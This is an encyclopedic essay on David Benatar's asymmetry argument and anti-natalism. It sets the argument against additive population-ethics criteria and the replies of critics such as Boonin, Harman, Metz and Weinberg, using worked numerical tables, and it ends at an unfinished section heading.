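# Benatar's asymmetry argument and whether an empty population can be best

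## What it means to say that no population would be best

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Most of its questions concern how many people there should be and how well they should live, but a more extreme one is whether the best outcome could be an *empty population*, in which nobody exists. The South African philosopher David Benatar argues for something close to this. He holds that coming into existence is always a harm and that it would be better if there were no new people. Some criteria that economists use to compare populations can also rank an empty population first, for reasons independent of Benatar's argument.

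In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagined that everyone chooses to have no children in order to live for a thousand years, so that human history ends when they die. He expected some pessimists to say this would not be bad, because they think it wrong to inflict on children the suffering that most lives contain. He found this view fairly plausible for earlier centuries, but added that our successors would be able to prevent most suffering. This kind of pessimism depends on how lives go, so good enough lives would refute it. Benatar's main argument is different, because he means it to hold for every life that contains anything bad.

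Benatar published the asymmetry argument in July 1997, in an *American Philosophical Quarterly* paper called "Why It Is Better Never to Come into Existence". Luca Lo Sapio later translated it into Italian as *Perché è meglio non venire mai al mondo* (2022). Its central claim is that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys that absence, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. Benatar called this the *basic asymmetry* in *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to critics. He lays it out as a four-part matrix and concludes that existing has no advantage over never existing, while never existing has a real advantage over existing.

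In his 1997 paper, Benatar allowed that existence might be bad enough to make it wrong to have children, but he did not want to condemn lightly something that people value so much. He concluded only that having children is not morally desirable, and that it would be preferable for our species to die out. He dropped this caution in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), where he argued that coming into existence is always a serious harm, that procreation is always wrong, that it is wrong not to abort foetuses in the earlier stages of gestation, and that it would be better if humanity became extinct because no new people came into being. Philosophers call the view that it is wrong to have children *anti-natalism*. Only the claim about extinction directly compares a world with further people to a world without them, and deriving it from the harm to each person takes a further step.

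### Adding up lives

Welfare economists usually compare populations by adding. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, start from *lifetime utility*, a number for how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. They define a *neutral life* as one that is as good for the person as a life with no experiences, and by convention they give it a lifetime utility of zero. A life above zero is worth living and a life below zero is not. Many economic models calculate utility from what people consume, and in those models *neutral consumption* is the level at which the formula gives a neutral life. (With plain logarithmic utility it is one unit of consumption, whatever the unit happens to be.)

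On the *total view*, one population is better than another if the sum of its lifetime utilities is larger. On a *critical-level view*, one first subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's lifetime utility, and then adds. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the lifetime utilities of *n* people and α is the critical level, the two scores are:

- Total view: *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ
- Critical-level view: (*u*₁ − α) + (*u*₂ − α) + … + (*u*ₙ − α)

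The total view is the special case in which the critical level, α, is zero. Adding a person whose life is exactly at the critical level, without changing anyone else's life, leaves the outcome as good as before. If the critical level is positive, a new life therefore has to exceed it to improve the world, and a life can be worth living and still fall below it.

An empty population has no utilities to add, and a sum with no terms is zero. This zero is only the total that a populated world must exceed to be better than an empty one. It does not mean that people who never exist have neutral lives, since there are no such people.

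Suppose Ada's life contains 10 units of good and 1 of bad, Bruno's contains 4 and 2, and Clara's contains 2 and 5. If lifetime utility is the good minus the bad, their lifetime utilities are 9, 2 and −3. The total is 8, so on the total view it is better that the three exist than that nobody does. A critical-level view with a level of 4 subtracts 4 from each lifetime utility before adding them. The total is then 5 − 2 − 7 = −4, so on this view it is better that nobody exists than that these three do.

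This does not yet make the empty population *best*, though. If Ada could exist without the other two, a population of just her would score 5, which is higher than the empty population's zero. An additive criterion ranks the empty population first only if every other available population scores below zero, so whether it is best depends on the alternatives as well as the criterion. Blackorby and his colleagues also assume that any two populations can be ranked. Some philosophers deny this because they think two outcomes can be *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If an empty world and a populated one were incomparable, the empty world would not be worse, but it would not be best.

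### Three routes to an empty world

The same three lives illustrate different ways of concluding that nobody should exist. The last column below counts only the bad in each life.

| | Good | Bad | Total view | Critical level of 4 | Only the bad counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 1 | 9 | 5 | −1 |
| Bruno | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Clara | 2 | 5 | −3 | −7 | −5 |
| All three | 16 | 8 | 8 | −4 | −8 |
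| Nobody | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One way an empty population could be best is if the available lives are bad on balance. If the only people we could create had lives like Clara's, the total view would favour creating nobody. Few would dispute the ethics, since hardly anyone thinks it good to fill a world with lives that are not worth living. Anyone who argues this way has to defend the claim that the lives are bad and the choice of where zero lies on the scale of wellbeing.

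A critical level can also make an empty population best. Bruno's life is good for him, but it falls below a critical level of 4, so it makes the world worse. If a world could support only lives like Bruno's, an empty population would be best on this view, even though nobody in the populated alternatives would have a bad life. The dispute is then about why the critical level should be 4, and why a life that is good for the person who lives it should make things worse.

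The remaining route, which Benatar's asymmetry takes, is to count only the bad when comparing a life with non-existence. Even Ada's excellent life is then worse than non-existence because it contains one unit of bad, and making it ten times as pleasant would change nothing. (The column simplifies Benatar's argument, which compares existing with never existing for one person at a time and does not add up scores across a population.) A survey showing that most people live very well would not weaken the argument, because it needs only the premise that every life contains some bad.

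Benatar is also a pessimist who thinks human lives are bad on balance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism*, he holds that even the best lives are very bad, and that people who are glad to have been born are mostly deluded about how good their lives are. In his 1997 paper, Benatar separated this pessimism from the asymmetry, noting that one can accept that it is better never to exist and still deny that existing is a great harm. The asymmetry therefore supports at most the claim that coming into existence is a harm, and the book's further claim that the harm is *serious* depends on the pessimism. A critic who shows that most lives go well has answered the pessimism but not the asymmetry. Even if the asymmetry is mistaken, human lives might still be bad enough for the total view to favour an empty world.

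### Better for whom?

Something has *personal* value if it is good or bad for a particular person. It has *impersonal* value if it makes the world better or worse, whether or not it is good or bad for anyone in it. The two usually go together, but they can differ when our choices determine who exists. In *Problems of Population Theory*, McMahan (1981) described a woman with a temporary condition that would cause any child she conceived now to be handicapped. If she waits, she will have a different child without the handicap. Most people think she should wait. But if she does not, and the handicapped child has a life worth living, we cannot say that waiting would have been better for that child, who would never have existed. Anyone who thinks it is worse not to wait therefore seems to need the idea of impersonal value.

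The additive criteria are impersonal in that they rank populations by how good the outcomes are for society, so they can rank the empty population without it being good for anyone. Blackorby and colleagues hold that one can ask whether a life is good for the person living it, but not whether the person gained by being created, since someone who does not exist cannot gain or lose. On their account, comparisons of what is good *for a person* make sense only between alternatives in which that person is alive.

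When Benatar writes that it is better never to exist, he means better judged by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. This is a personal judgement, but he does not mean better for the non-existent, because there are no such people. Following the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, he compares a person's existence with a state of affairs in which that person is missing, rather than with a condition that the missing person is in. So he and the economists can both say "it would be better if nobody existed" and mean different things by "better".

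### Not creating people and killing them

Neither Benatar nor the defenders of critical levels accept that if it is better never to exist, we would all be better off dead.

Under the additive criteria, killing someone does not remove them from the sum, because a population includes everyone who ever lives. It only shortens their life and changes their lifetime utility. Blackorby and colleagues give an example with a critical level of 2. Two people exist, with lifetime utilities of 4 and 1, and the score is (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. Suppose that ending the second person's life early would reduce their lifetime utility to 0. The score would then fall to (4 − 2) + (0 − 2) = 0. If instead only the first person exists, the score is 2 without creating the second person and 1 with them. It is therefore better not to create the second person, but worse to end their life early once they exist. This result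 depends on using utilities for whole lives. Applied year by year, a positive critical level could seem to recommend ending lives that are worth living.

Benatar reaches a similar position by distinguishing lives *worth starting*, which it would be good to create, from lives *worth continuing*, which are good to go on with once begun. He thinks that no life is worth starting but that many are worth continuing. He argues that never having existed does not happen to anyone, whereas death happens to the person who dies, and he regards death as a grave evil even at ninety. He counts the fact that we will die among the harms of being born. Several critics reject the distinction and ask why a life worth starting should not simply be one that will be worth continuing.

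We can't bring about an empty population, because people have already lived, but the idea still bears on extinction. Suppose that everyone who has lived so far, or is alive now, fares equally well whether or not new people follow. Under the total and critical-level views, their contributions to the value of the two outcomes are then equal and cancel out, which leaves a comparison between the additional people and nobody. This supposition favours extinction, since the last generation would actually grow old with no younger people to run the farms and hospitals.

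### Happy and miserable children before Benatar

The idea that good and bad lives might count differently entered modern philosophy through an attempt to defend utilitarianism. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) replied to the common objection that utilitarians must think we ought to have as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness exceeds their misery. He answered that for a utilitarian, a moral reason has to come from a change in somebody's happiness. He imagined a country, Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise. In fact, a city of extremely happy Martians is about to become part of Fervia. The average goes up, but no Fervian is any happier. Narveson thought that having a happy child raised the general happiness only in the king's sense, since the child did not exist before and so cannot be happier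 than it was.

Narveson argued that a child who would be miserable is a different case. A duty to relieve people's suffering applies to whoever exists, and one can break it only if there is an actual person whose suffering one failed to prevent or relieve. A couple who knowingly have a child with a painful hereditary disease have therefore failed that child, whereas a couple who decide against having a happy child have failed nobody. Narveson later summed up the position by saying that utilitarianism commits one to making people happy, but not to making happy people.

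Narveson ends his paper by asking whether a universe containing people would be morally better than one containing none. He thought it would not be, at least on utilitarian grounds, and he attributed the preference for a populated universe to taste. His position is much weaker than Benatar's, because he did not claim that the empty universe would be better.

Fourteen years later, in a review of a collection to which Narveson had contributed, McMahan gave the name "the Asymmetry" to the view that we have a strong moral reason not to create a life worse than no life, but no reason, or only a relatively weak one, to create a life worth living. It is now often called the *procreation asymmetry*. McMahan thought that common sense supported the view but that Narveson had not managed to explain it. Narveson held that being conceived can neither benefit nor harm a person. This explains why we have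 no duty to have happy children, but it also removes the obvious objection to having miserable ones. McMahan suspected that Narveson was tacitly relying on a different principle, that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some actual person. That principle could count against having a miserable child, who would be such a person, but not against failing to have a happy one, who would never exist. But this works only if being conceived can be bad for someone, which Narveson had denied, and it gives the woman with the temporary condition no reason to wait. Twenty-seven years later, McMahan still found the asymmetry intuitively compelling and "extraordinarily difficult to defend or justify".

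The procreation asymmetry concerns whole lives, whereas Benatar's basic asymmetry concerns the pains and pleasures within each life. Someone who accepts only the procreation asymmetry can hold that Ada's life, with its ten units of good and one of bad, gives us no reason for her sake either to create her or not to. Benatar thinks that creating her would harm her. He accepts both asymmetries and argues that the basic one best explains why so many people accept the other.

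## Benatar's argument from pain and pleasure

Benatar builds his argument on four claims about pain and pleasure. Hardly anyone would dispute the two about their presence. The two about their absence make up the basic asymmetry.

1. Pain is bad when it occurs.
2. Pleasure is good when it occurs.
3. When pain does not occur, that is good, whether or not anyone is there to enjoy being without it.
4. When pleasure does not occur, that is not bad, unless someone misses out on it.

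Pain and pleasure stand here for all harms and benefits. David Spurrett wanted to add an individual human life as a further good whose absence is bad. Benatar replied that "pain" can be read as "pain and other harms" and "pleasure" as "pleasure and other benefits". He also doubted that the absence of a human life is bad if it deprives nobody.

To apply the claims, Benatar compares a scenario in which some person, X, exists with one in which X never does. In his 1997 paper, Benatar set this out as a matrix:

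| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

### Reading across the table

Piller (2022), in *Benatar's Anti-Natalism*, describes the argument as evaluating, then comparing, then aggregating. The table contains the evaluations. The comparisons run across each row, and the aggregation combines the two rows into a verdict on whether it is better for X to exist.

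In the row for pain, never existing has an advantage. If X exists, there is pain, which is bad. If X never exists, that pain is absent, which is better.

In the row for pleasure, X's pleasures are good for X, but their absence is not bad if X never exists, because nobody is deprived of them. By "not bad" Benatar means *not worse* than the pleasures would have been. He infers that the pleasures are not better than their absence, and so are not an advantage of existing. Since never existing has an advantage and existing has none, he concludes that never existing is preferable and that coming into existence harms X.

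An optimist would subtract the pains of X's life from its pleasures and call the life worth starting if any pleasure was left over. Benatar objects that this compares only the two cells in the left-hand column, which measures how good X's life is but not whether it is better than X never existing. He also offers a diagonal comparison. The pleasures X enjoys by existing and the pains avoided by never existing are both good, but only existing also has something bad about it. This version is less persuasive, because someone who would happily accept a small harm for a large benefit has no reason to be swayed by the fact that only one option contains any harm.

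The main argument depends on the row for pleasure, where one would expect "good" to be better than "not bad", but Benatar denies that it is. Yoshizawa (2021), in *A Dilemma for Benatar's Asymmetry Argument*, grants Benatar's assumptions for the sake of argument but remarks that it is not clear why "good" isn't better here. After all, a pleasant state is better than a neutral one.

Benatar answers this in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) by distinguishing two ways in which a pleasure can be absent. In an example from Piller, none of the guests turn up to a party, so the host misses out and is worse off than if they had come. But if X never exists, there is no X to be in a dull or neutral state, and so no state for X's pleasures to be better than.

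Benatar also considers two ways of making the table symmetrical. The first calls the absence of pleasure bad. We would then have to regret, for X's sake, that X never came into existence, and he thinks this is not regrettable. The second calls the absence of pain merely "not bad" and the absence of pleasure "not good". He finds this too weak, because he thinks avoiding the pains of existence is positively good.

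Both replies appeal to moral judgements about people who never exist, and so does Benatar's case for the asymmetry itself. Yoshizawa (2022) points out in *Reconstructing David Benatar's Asymmetry Argument* that the only positive support Benatar gives the asymmetry is its power to explain such judgements. On this reading, the rest of his discussion serves to show that the asymmetry is consistent.

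### Good for someone who never exists

Benatar's claim that absent pain is good even if nobody enjoys it has puzzled many readers, because it is unclear whom it is good for. He again judges by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. If someone is in pain now, he argues, the absence of that pain would have been good for them, even if it required that they never exist. We can judge the same way when someone never exists, without knowing who they would have been. Benatar admits that this is a loose sense of "good for".

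"Good" in this cell of the table therefore means "better than the pain". We often use the word this way. Piller imagines telling someone who has fallen off a roof that it is good they only broke a leg. A broken leg is bad, but it is better than what usually happens to people who fall off roofs. We might also say it was good for a man that he died before his misdeeds came to light, even though he was not alive to enjoy escaping the outrage.

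Benatar contrasts this *relative* value with *intrinsic* value, the value something has in itself. He thinks pain is intrinsically bad and pleasure intrinsically good, and that the absence of either, where nobody exists, is intrinsically neutral. So the intrinsic values are symmetrical. The asymmetry appears only when he compares absence with presence, because he thinks absent pain is better than pain but absent pleasure is not worse than pleasure.

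Some critics, including Jeff McMahan and Elizabeth Harman, have argued that the absence of pain where nobody exists can only be good impersonally. In a 2013 reply, which Piller quotes, Benatar denied that he was making an impersonal evaluation.

He has good reason to insist on this, because his conclusion is that existence harms the person who exists, and showing that the world would be better without X would not show that X had been harmed. The impersonal reading would also threaten the asymmetry. If the absence of X's pain makes the world better, the absence of X's pleasure would seem to make it worse. Draper (2023) points out in *Benatar and Beyond* that Benatar neither affirms nor denies that a very happy life improves the world. One could therefore accept Benatar's argument about X and still think, on impersonal grounds, that a world with happy people is better than an empty one.

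But the personal reading, which judges by the interests X would have had, does not produce the asymmetry. Those interests include pleasure as well as avoiding pain. Benatar can say that X's interest in pleasure never exists and so never goes unsatisfied, but X's interest in avoiding pain never exists either. The reading explains how absent pain could be good for someone, but Benatar still needs another reason to treat absent pleasure differently.

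### The Lucky Child

David Boonin's reply to Benatar, *Better to Be* (2012), gives an example that makes the argument easier to test. A Lucky Couple can conceive a Lucky Child, who will experience 1,000,000 units of pleasure and 100 units of pain. If lifetime utility is pleasure minus pain, the child's is 999,900. The total view then counts the child's existence as enormously better than nobody existing, and so does a critical-level view unless its critical level is also enormous. Boonin thinks it is fine to conceive the child.

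On Benatar's comparison, the 100 units of pain are bad for the child and would not occur if he never existed, so never existing has an advantage. The 1,000,000 units of pleasure are good for the child, but if he never existed, their absence would deprive nobody, so they give existing no advantage. The Lucky Couple therefore harm their child by conceiving him. Removing 99 of the 100 units of pain would not change this verdict. Benatar says the child may be lucky compared with other children, but is not lucky enough if he is brought into existence.

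Boonin, as Benatar understands him, gives the natural response that the absence of pain is not better if the pain must be endured for pleasures that more than make up for it. Benatar thinks the absence of pain is always an advantage of never existing, and that we must then ask separately whether the absence of pleasure is a disadvantage.

We could separate the questions like this in ordinary choices too, and usually it would make no difference. Skipping a vaccination has the advantage that you avoid a sore arm and the disadvantage that you may catch the disease, which is why most of us get vaccinated. Benatar thinks that never conceiving the Lucky Child has an advantage, like avoiding the sore arm, but no disadvantage to weigh against it.

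Thaddeus Metz objected that we need to know how much good and bad there is before we can conclude that existence is a harm. Benatar replied that the amounts don't matter if we accept his evaluations of the four cells. If one scenario has an advantage, however small, and the other has none, there is nothing to weigh that advantage against. This seems right as a description of his argument. Anyone who wants the million units to count has to reject his evaluation of absent pleasure or deny that the two rows combine as he supposes.

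The table does not show how much the Lucky Child is harmed by existing. In the 1997 paper, Benatar wrote that the more the good in a life outweighs the bad, the less of a disadvantage it is to exist, which suggests that the Lucky Child is hardly harmed at all. This is difficult to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because if pleasures are not an advantage over never existing, it is unclear how more of them could make existence less of a disadvantage. Counting only the pain would give a harm of 100 units, however pleasant the child's life was.

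### Why absent pleasure does not get a zero

An obvious way to resist the conclusion is to put numbers in the table. Pain gets a negative number and pleasure a positive one. Absent pain is good, so it gets a positive number as large as the pain is bad. Absent pleasure is neither good nor bad, so it gets zero. For the Lucky Child, this gives:

| | Child exists | Child never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | −100 | +100 |
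| Pleasure | +1,000,000 | 0 |
| Total | 999,900 | 100 |

Existing scores much higher than never existing in this example. In general, if a life contains *p* units of pleasure and *q* units of pain, existing scores *p* − *q* and never existing scores *q*, so existing is better whenever *p* is more than twice *q*.

Benatar rejects this proposal in his book. A zero beside 1,000,000 implies that pleasure is an advantage over its absence, which he denies. He repeated in 2012 that zero inaccurately represents "not bad", because he means "not worse than the pleasure". So a critic who enters the zero is rejecting the claim about absent pleasure, at least in Benatar's sense, rather than accepting all four claims and showing that the conclusion doesn't follow.

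The proposal is also rather muddled, because its table mixes two kinds of value. The zero is the intrinsic value of absent pleasure. Benatar thinks absent pain is intrinsically neutral too, but the +100 expresses how much better it is not to have the pain. That pain already appears in the other column as −100, so the table counts it twice, which is why pleasure has to be more than double the pain before existing is better. If the table used intrinsic values throughout, both cells on the right would be zero and we would simply subtract the pain from the pleasure.

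No other number would suit Benatar better. The absence of the Lucky Child's pleasure would need a value of at least 1,000,000 to be no worse than the pleasure itself. For a child with twice as much pleasure, the absence would need a value of at least 2,000,000, even though both values describe a situation in which nobody experiences anything. Benatar says it is a mistake to ask for the correct values. That is consistent, but his comparisons then do not work like comparisons of quantities, and critics have questioned whether they can form a coherent ranking.

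Benatar also objects to the numbers on the grounds that the quality of a life depends on the amount of pain as well as its ratio to pleasure. He thinks that past a certain threshold of pain, no amount of pleasure can compensate. This might rule out some lives with a great deal of both, but it doesn't help much against the Lucky Child, who has very little pain.

### Sick and Healthy

For readers who still doubt that something good could fail to be an advantage, Benatar offers an analogy with two people who both exist. Sick regularly falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy cannot recover quickly but never falls ill.

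| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Capacity for quick recovery | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

Sick's capacity for quick recovery is good for him, because he would be worse off without it. Yet it does not make him better off than Healthy in any way, since Healthy has no use for it. It is better to be Healthy however quickly Sick recovers. Benatar thinks the pleasures of existence, like this capacity, are good for those who have them but are not an advantage over never existing.

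He also uses the analogy against the numerical table. Suppose Sick is ill for ten days and would have been ill for forty without his quick recovery. He gets −10 for the illness and +30 for the days he is spared, a total of 20. Healthy gets +10 for the absence of illness and 0 for the absence of quick recovery, a total of 10. On these numbers it is better to be Sick, which is absurd. Benatar concludes that the zero must be wrong here, and therefore in the case of existence too. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second follows only if absent pleasure is relevantly like Healthy's missing capacity for quick recovery.

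Brill (2012), in *Sick and Healthy*, argues that pleasure is not analogous to quick recovery. Quick recovery is an *instrumental* good, valuable only because it reduces the days of illness, so it is worth nothing to someone who never gets ill. Pleasure is good in itself and is worth having without any prior misfortune, but the analogy treats it as if it were only instrumentally good. Brill holds that the presence of an intrinsic good is always good, and that its absence is therefore relatively bad, even if the absence is neutral in itself. He thinks it more reasonable to apply this logic to people who never exist than to switch to the logic of instrumental goods.

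Benatar anticipated part of this objection in the book. He says any analogy between two *existing* people must use an instrumental good, because the absence of an intrinsic good could always count as a deprivation for someone who exists. He wants a case in which a good is absent and nobody is deprived, and Healthy provides one. In his 2012 reply, Benatar added that Brill had made too much of the analogy, which he himself had meant as an illustration or, at most, a further argument, so the asymmetry could hold without it.

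His main answer to Brill is that "pleasure is intrinsically good" can mean two things:

- It is intrinsically good that sentient beings *have* pleasure.
- It is intrinsically good that *there be* sentient beings with pleasure.

In the first sense, pleasure is good in itself, but only for the beings who have it. In the second sense, pleasure is good without qualification, so a world without beings to enjoy it lacks something of value. Brill's objection depends on the second sense, which Benatar thinks we should reject because it would give us some reason to make happy people.

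To show how odd this would be, he imagines beings called *shmersons*, who would get a lot of pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. There are no shmersons, and the practice means nothing to any being that does exist. Benatar finds it bizarre to suppose that things are worse because nobody is enjoying it.

This reply shows that one can believe pleasure is intrinsically good without believing that its absence is always bad, but it does not show that we should think of absent pleasure as Benatar does. Even if pleasure is good only for those who have it, someone might say that a life full of pleasure is better *for the Lucky Child* than never existing, without claiming that it makes the world better. The shmersons example does not settle this, because it concerns whether their absence makes things worse, not whether existing would be good for them.

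The analogy has the same gap. Healthy is not deprived, because he is never ill, which is better than recovering quickly. A person who never exists is not deprived either, but that is because there is no such person. Brill can accept that neither is deprived and still maintain that only Healthy's case shows that a good can fail to be an advantage.

### A life with nothing bad in it

Benatar's argument works only if each life contains something bad. If a life contained only good, never existing would have no advantage in the row for pain, and existing would still have none in the row for pleasure. Benatar accepts this result, and Brown (2013), in *Reply to Benatar*, quotes him as saying that such a life "is neither a harm nor a benefit" and that we should be indifferent between it and never existing. This is why, as Yoshizawa notes, Benatar claims that coming into existence is always a harm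 but not that it is necessarily one. The claim that it is always a harm depends on every actual life containing something bad, which seems safe to assume, since all of us will die and most of us will be ill or bereaved first.

Brown reports that Benatar thinks never existing is better than existing with neither pleasure nor pain. This is perhaps because, on his claim about absent pleasure, a person who exists without ever feeling pleasure *is* deprived of it. Such a life is close to what the economists call a neutral life, and on the total view adding a neutral life makes the world neither better nor worse. But Benatar would count such a life as a harm to the person who lived it.

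Benatar's argument implies indifference between a perfect life and no life at all, but even the slightest pain makes coming into existence a harm. He considers a blissful life with only a single pin-prick of pain and holds that it is worse than never existing, because never existing would have spared the person that pain. He tries to make this conclusion easier to accept by pointing out that the harm is tiny. If all lives were like this, he says, the benefits to other people, including the parents, would easily outweigh the harm of creating the person.

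## Moral judgements offered as evidence for the asymmetry

Benatar regards the basic asymmetry as a fundamental moral truth. He suspects that most people accept it until they see its implications, and then look for a reason to reject it, so he also supports it with an *inference to the best explanation*. He lists four judgements that he thinks we already make about creating people, and claims that the basic asymmetry explains them best.

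### The four judgements

The judgement about *procreational duties* is that we have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy. This is the procreation asymmetry put in terms of duty. Benatar's explanation is that we must avoid creating miserable people because their suffering would be bad and its absence is good. A happy person's pleasure would be good for them, but if we never create them, its absence is not bad because nobody is deprived of it, so we have no duty to create them.

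*Prospective beneficence* concerns the reasons people might give beforehand for having or not having a child. Benatar thinks it is strange to say that you are having a child so that the child will benefit, but not strange to say that you are not having one because the child would suffer. In Yoshizawa's reconstruction of the explanation, the child's pain would be bad, so it counts against having the child. The child's pleasure would be good, but it gives you no reason to have the child, because its absence would not be bad.

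*Retrospective beneficence* concerns regret for a child's sake. Parents whose child suffers terribly can regret, for the child's sake, that they had the child, because the child has to live with the suffering. A couple who decided against having a happy child may regret it for their own sake, but Benatar thinks they cannot regret it for the child's, since there is no child who misses the happiness.

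Benatar used these three judgements in 1997. In his book he added a fourth, about *distant suffering and absent happy people*. We are sad when we learn that people in a faraway country are suffering, but we don't grieve that an uninhabited island has no happy people living on it. He again explains the difference by saying the suffering is bad and the missing happiness is not.

All four explanations assume that a good gives us no duty, reason or cause for regret unless its absence would be bad. But as Yoshizawa points out, we might still have a weak reason to create someone who would enjoy a pleasure, even if the absence of that pleasure is not bad.

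Harman (2009), in a critical study of Benatar's book, finds two more judgements that might support him. First, in a case like McMahan's, most people think that a woman with a temporary condition should wait before conceiving. This is no longer puzzling if the pains in a life harm the person we create and the pleasures are no benefit. Second, it seems wrong to create someone whose life would be much worse than normal. If everyone else had far fewer hardships than we do, we would probably think it wrong to create people with lives like ours. Benatar infers that the normal standard is too low. But both judgements support him only if we give up the judgement that ordinary people may have children, which most of us hold more firmly than either.

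### Rival explanations

Harman thinks we can explain the appeal of the basic asymmetry without accepting it. We have strong reasons not to cause suffering, including by creating people who would suffer horribly, and much weaker reasons to cause good experiences. When we refrain from creating a miserable person, we act rightly and avoid something bad. Harman thinks it does not follow that the absence of the suffering is itself good, though it is easy to make that inference.

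Her proposal seems to explain the judgement about duties, since a weak reason need not amount to a duty. It explains the judgement about prospective beneficence less well, because a weak reason is still a reason, and mentioning it should not seem strange. She does not discuss regret or distant people.

According to Yoshizawa, Benatar replied in *Still Better Never to Have Been* (2012) by treating Harman's proposal as a variant of one he had already rejected, on which we have duties to avoid causing harm but none to make anyone happy. He had objected in *Better Never to Have Been* that even people who believe in duties to make others happy rarely think these include a duty to create happy people. This seems a good reply to Harman too. If I have some reason to give my neighbour a pleasant afternoon, Harman needs to explain why I don't have a much stronger reason to create somebody who will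 enjoy thousands of such afternoons.

Metz proposed that starting a life is permissible if, and only if, the life would be worth continuing. He thought this simpler than Benatar's explanation because it refers only to what the life would be like, not to non-existence. Benatar replied that it merely restates the judgement about duties. Arguably it does not even restate that judgement, because whatever we are required to do is also permissible, so Metz's principle is compatible with a duty to create every happy person we can.

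Metz explained the judgements about prospective beneficence and regret differently, by calling the absence of pain "not bad" and the absence of pleasure "not good". Benatar objected that these evaluations are symmetrical and so can't explain why we treat pain and pleasure differently. If a child's pleasures would have been good and their absence is not good, Metz's account doesn't explain why we shouldn't regret that absence. Metz had no explanation of the judgement about distant and absent people. Benatar concluded that his own account is simpler because a single principle explains all four judgements.

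Rivka Weinberg thinks Benatar's conclusion is probably right but has not found an argument that supports it. She explains the judgements by saying that only those who exist at some time have interests, and that we have obligations only to people who do or will exist. This explains the judgements about regret well, because parents can regret setting back the interests of a suffering child, while a child who never exists has no interests to set back. It works equally well for the judgements about distant people who suffer and people who never came to exist on an uninhabited island.

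Benatar accepts that Weinberg can explain some of the judgements, but not those about duties and prospective beneficence. He asks us to consider a duty not to create a miserable person, Sad, and a duty to create a happy person, Happy.

| | If we violate the duty | If we fulfil the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Duty not to create Sad | Sad exists, and his interests suffer | Nobody exists who gains |
| Duty to create Happy | Nobody exists who loses | Happy exists, and his interests prosper |

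Weinberg compares a duty not to create Sad, who would have a bad life, with a duty to create Happy, who would have a good one. If we violate both duties, Sad will exist to complain and Happy won't, so only the duty not to create Sad seems real. But if we fulfil both, only Happy will exist to benefit, so the duty to create Happy is the one that seems to have a point. Benatar objects that Weinberg's principles give us no reason to focus on violating the duties rather than fulfilling them. His asymmetry could provide a reason, but then her explanation would depend on his.

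One might answer that we have a duty to do something only if there would be a victim if we failed to do it. In *Contemporary Anti-Natalism, Featuring Benatar's Better Never to Have Been*, Metz describes how Gerald Harrison uses this principle to argue for anti-natalism. Harrison reasons that everyone who comes into existence will suffer some harm and is therefore a victim. Metz wonders why duties should not require a beneficiary instead.

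Boonin's more elaborate explanation relies on two principles. His Relational Symmetry Principle treats pain and pleasure alike. For a person who will exist only if we create them, the absence of pain is better when it would better serve their potential interests, and the absence of pleasure is worse when its presence would better serve those interests. By this standard, the Lucky Child is better off existing. Under his Actual Persons Principle, it is wrong, other things being equal, to choose something that makes things worse for an actual person, meaning someone who exists at some time.

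Boonin applies these principles to a Cursed Child, who would have a terrible life, and a Blessed Child, who would have a wonderful one. If we create the Cursed Child, we make things worse for an actual person. If we don't create the Blessed Child, that is worse for him, but he never becomes actual, so we have done nothing wrong. McMahan had suspected Narveson of tacitly relying on a principle like this. It fits Boonin's view better than Narveson's, because Boonin accepts that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing.

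Benatar agrees that this explains the judgement about duties, but objects that the phrase about potential interests leaves open which lives are worth starting. Most people will say that existing serves the Lucky Child's interests, while Benatar will deny it. The phrase does leave this question open, but Boonin does not need his principles to settle it. To weaken the inference, he only has to show that someone can accept the judgement about duties without accepting the basic asymmetry.

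Benatar's next complaint is more serious. The Actual Persons Principle is about wrongdoing, so it can't explain the other three judgements, which are about reasons, regret and sadness. The Relational Symmetry Principle has to explain those, and it implies the opposite of each. If never existing is worse for the Blessed Child, it isn't strange to have him for his own sake. If we don't have him, we have something to regret on his behalf, even though we did nothing wrong, and we should also be sad about the uninhabited island. Benatar seems to be right that Boonin, who claimed to explain all four judgements, explains only one and contradicts the other three.

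Benatar also asks why we should worry about making things worse for actual people rather than about failing to make things better for them. A principle that condemned failing to make things better would concern actual people just as much, and together with Relational Symmetry it would oblige us to have happy children. If Boonin answers that preventing harm takes priority when we create people, Benatar thinks Boonin will still end up an anti-natalist, because most lives contain so much harm.

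The table below sets out which judgements each rival explains. "Disputed" means that the critic claims to explain the judgement and Benatar denies it.

| | Duties | Prospective beneficence | Regret | Distant and absent people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harman | Disputed | Partly | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Metz | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Not discussed |
| Weinberg | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
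| Boonin | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

Boonin's account of duties can't be combined with Weinberg's account of regret and absent people, because Boonin thinks that never existing is worse for the Blessed Child, while Weinberg thinks that a child who never exists has no interests for it to be worse for. So Benatar has an advantage in covering all four judgements with one principle. How much this matters depends on how much we need to explain all four, and on how willing we are to accept the anti-natalism that comes with his principle.

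*David Benatar's Argument from Asymmetry* rejects Benatar's attempt to support the argument by explaining other intuitions, but offers a qualified defence of it on different grounds. Draper accepts the asymmetry but not the conclusion Benatar draws from it.

### Whole lives and their parts

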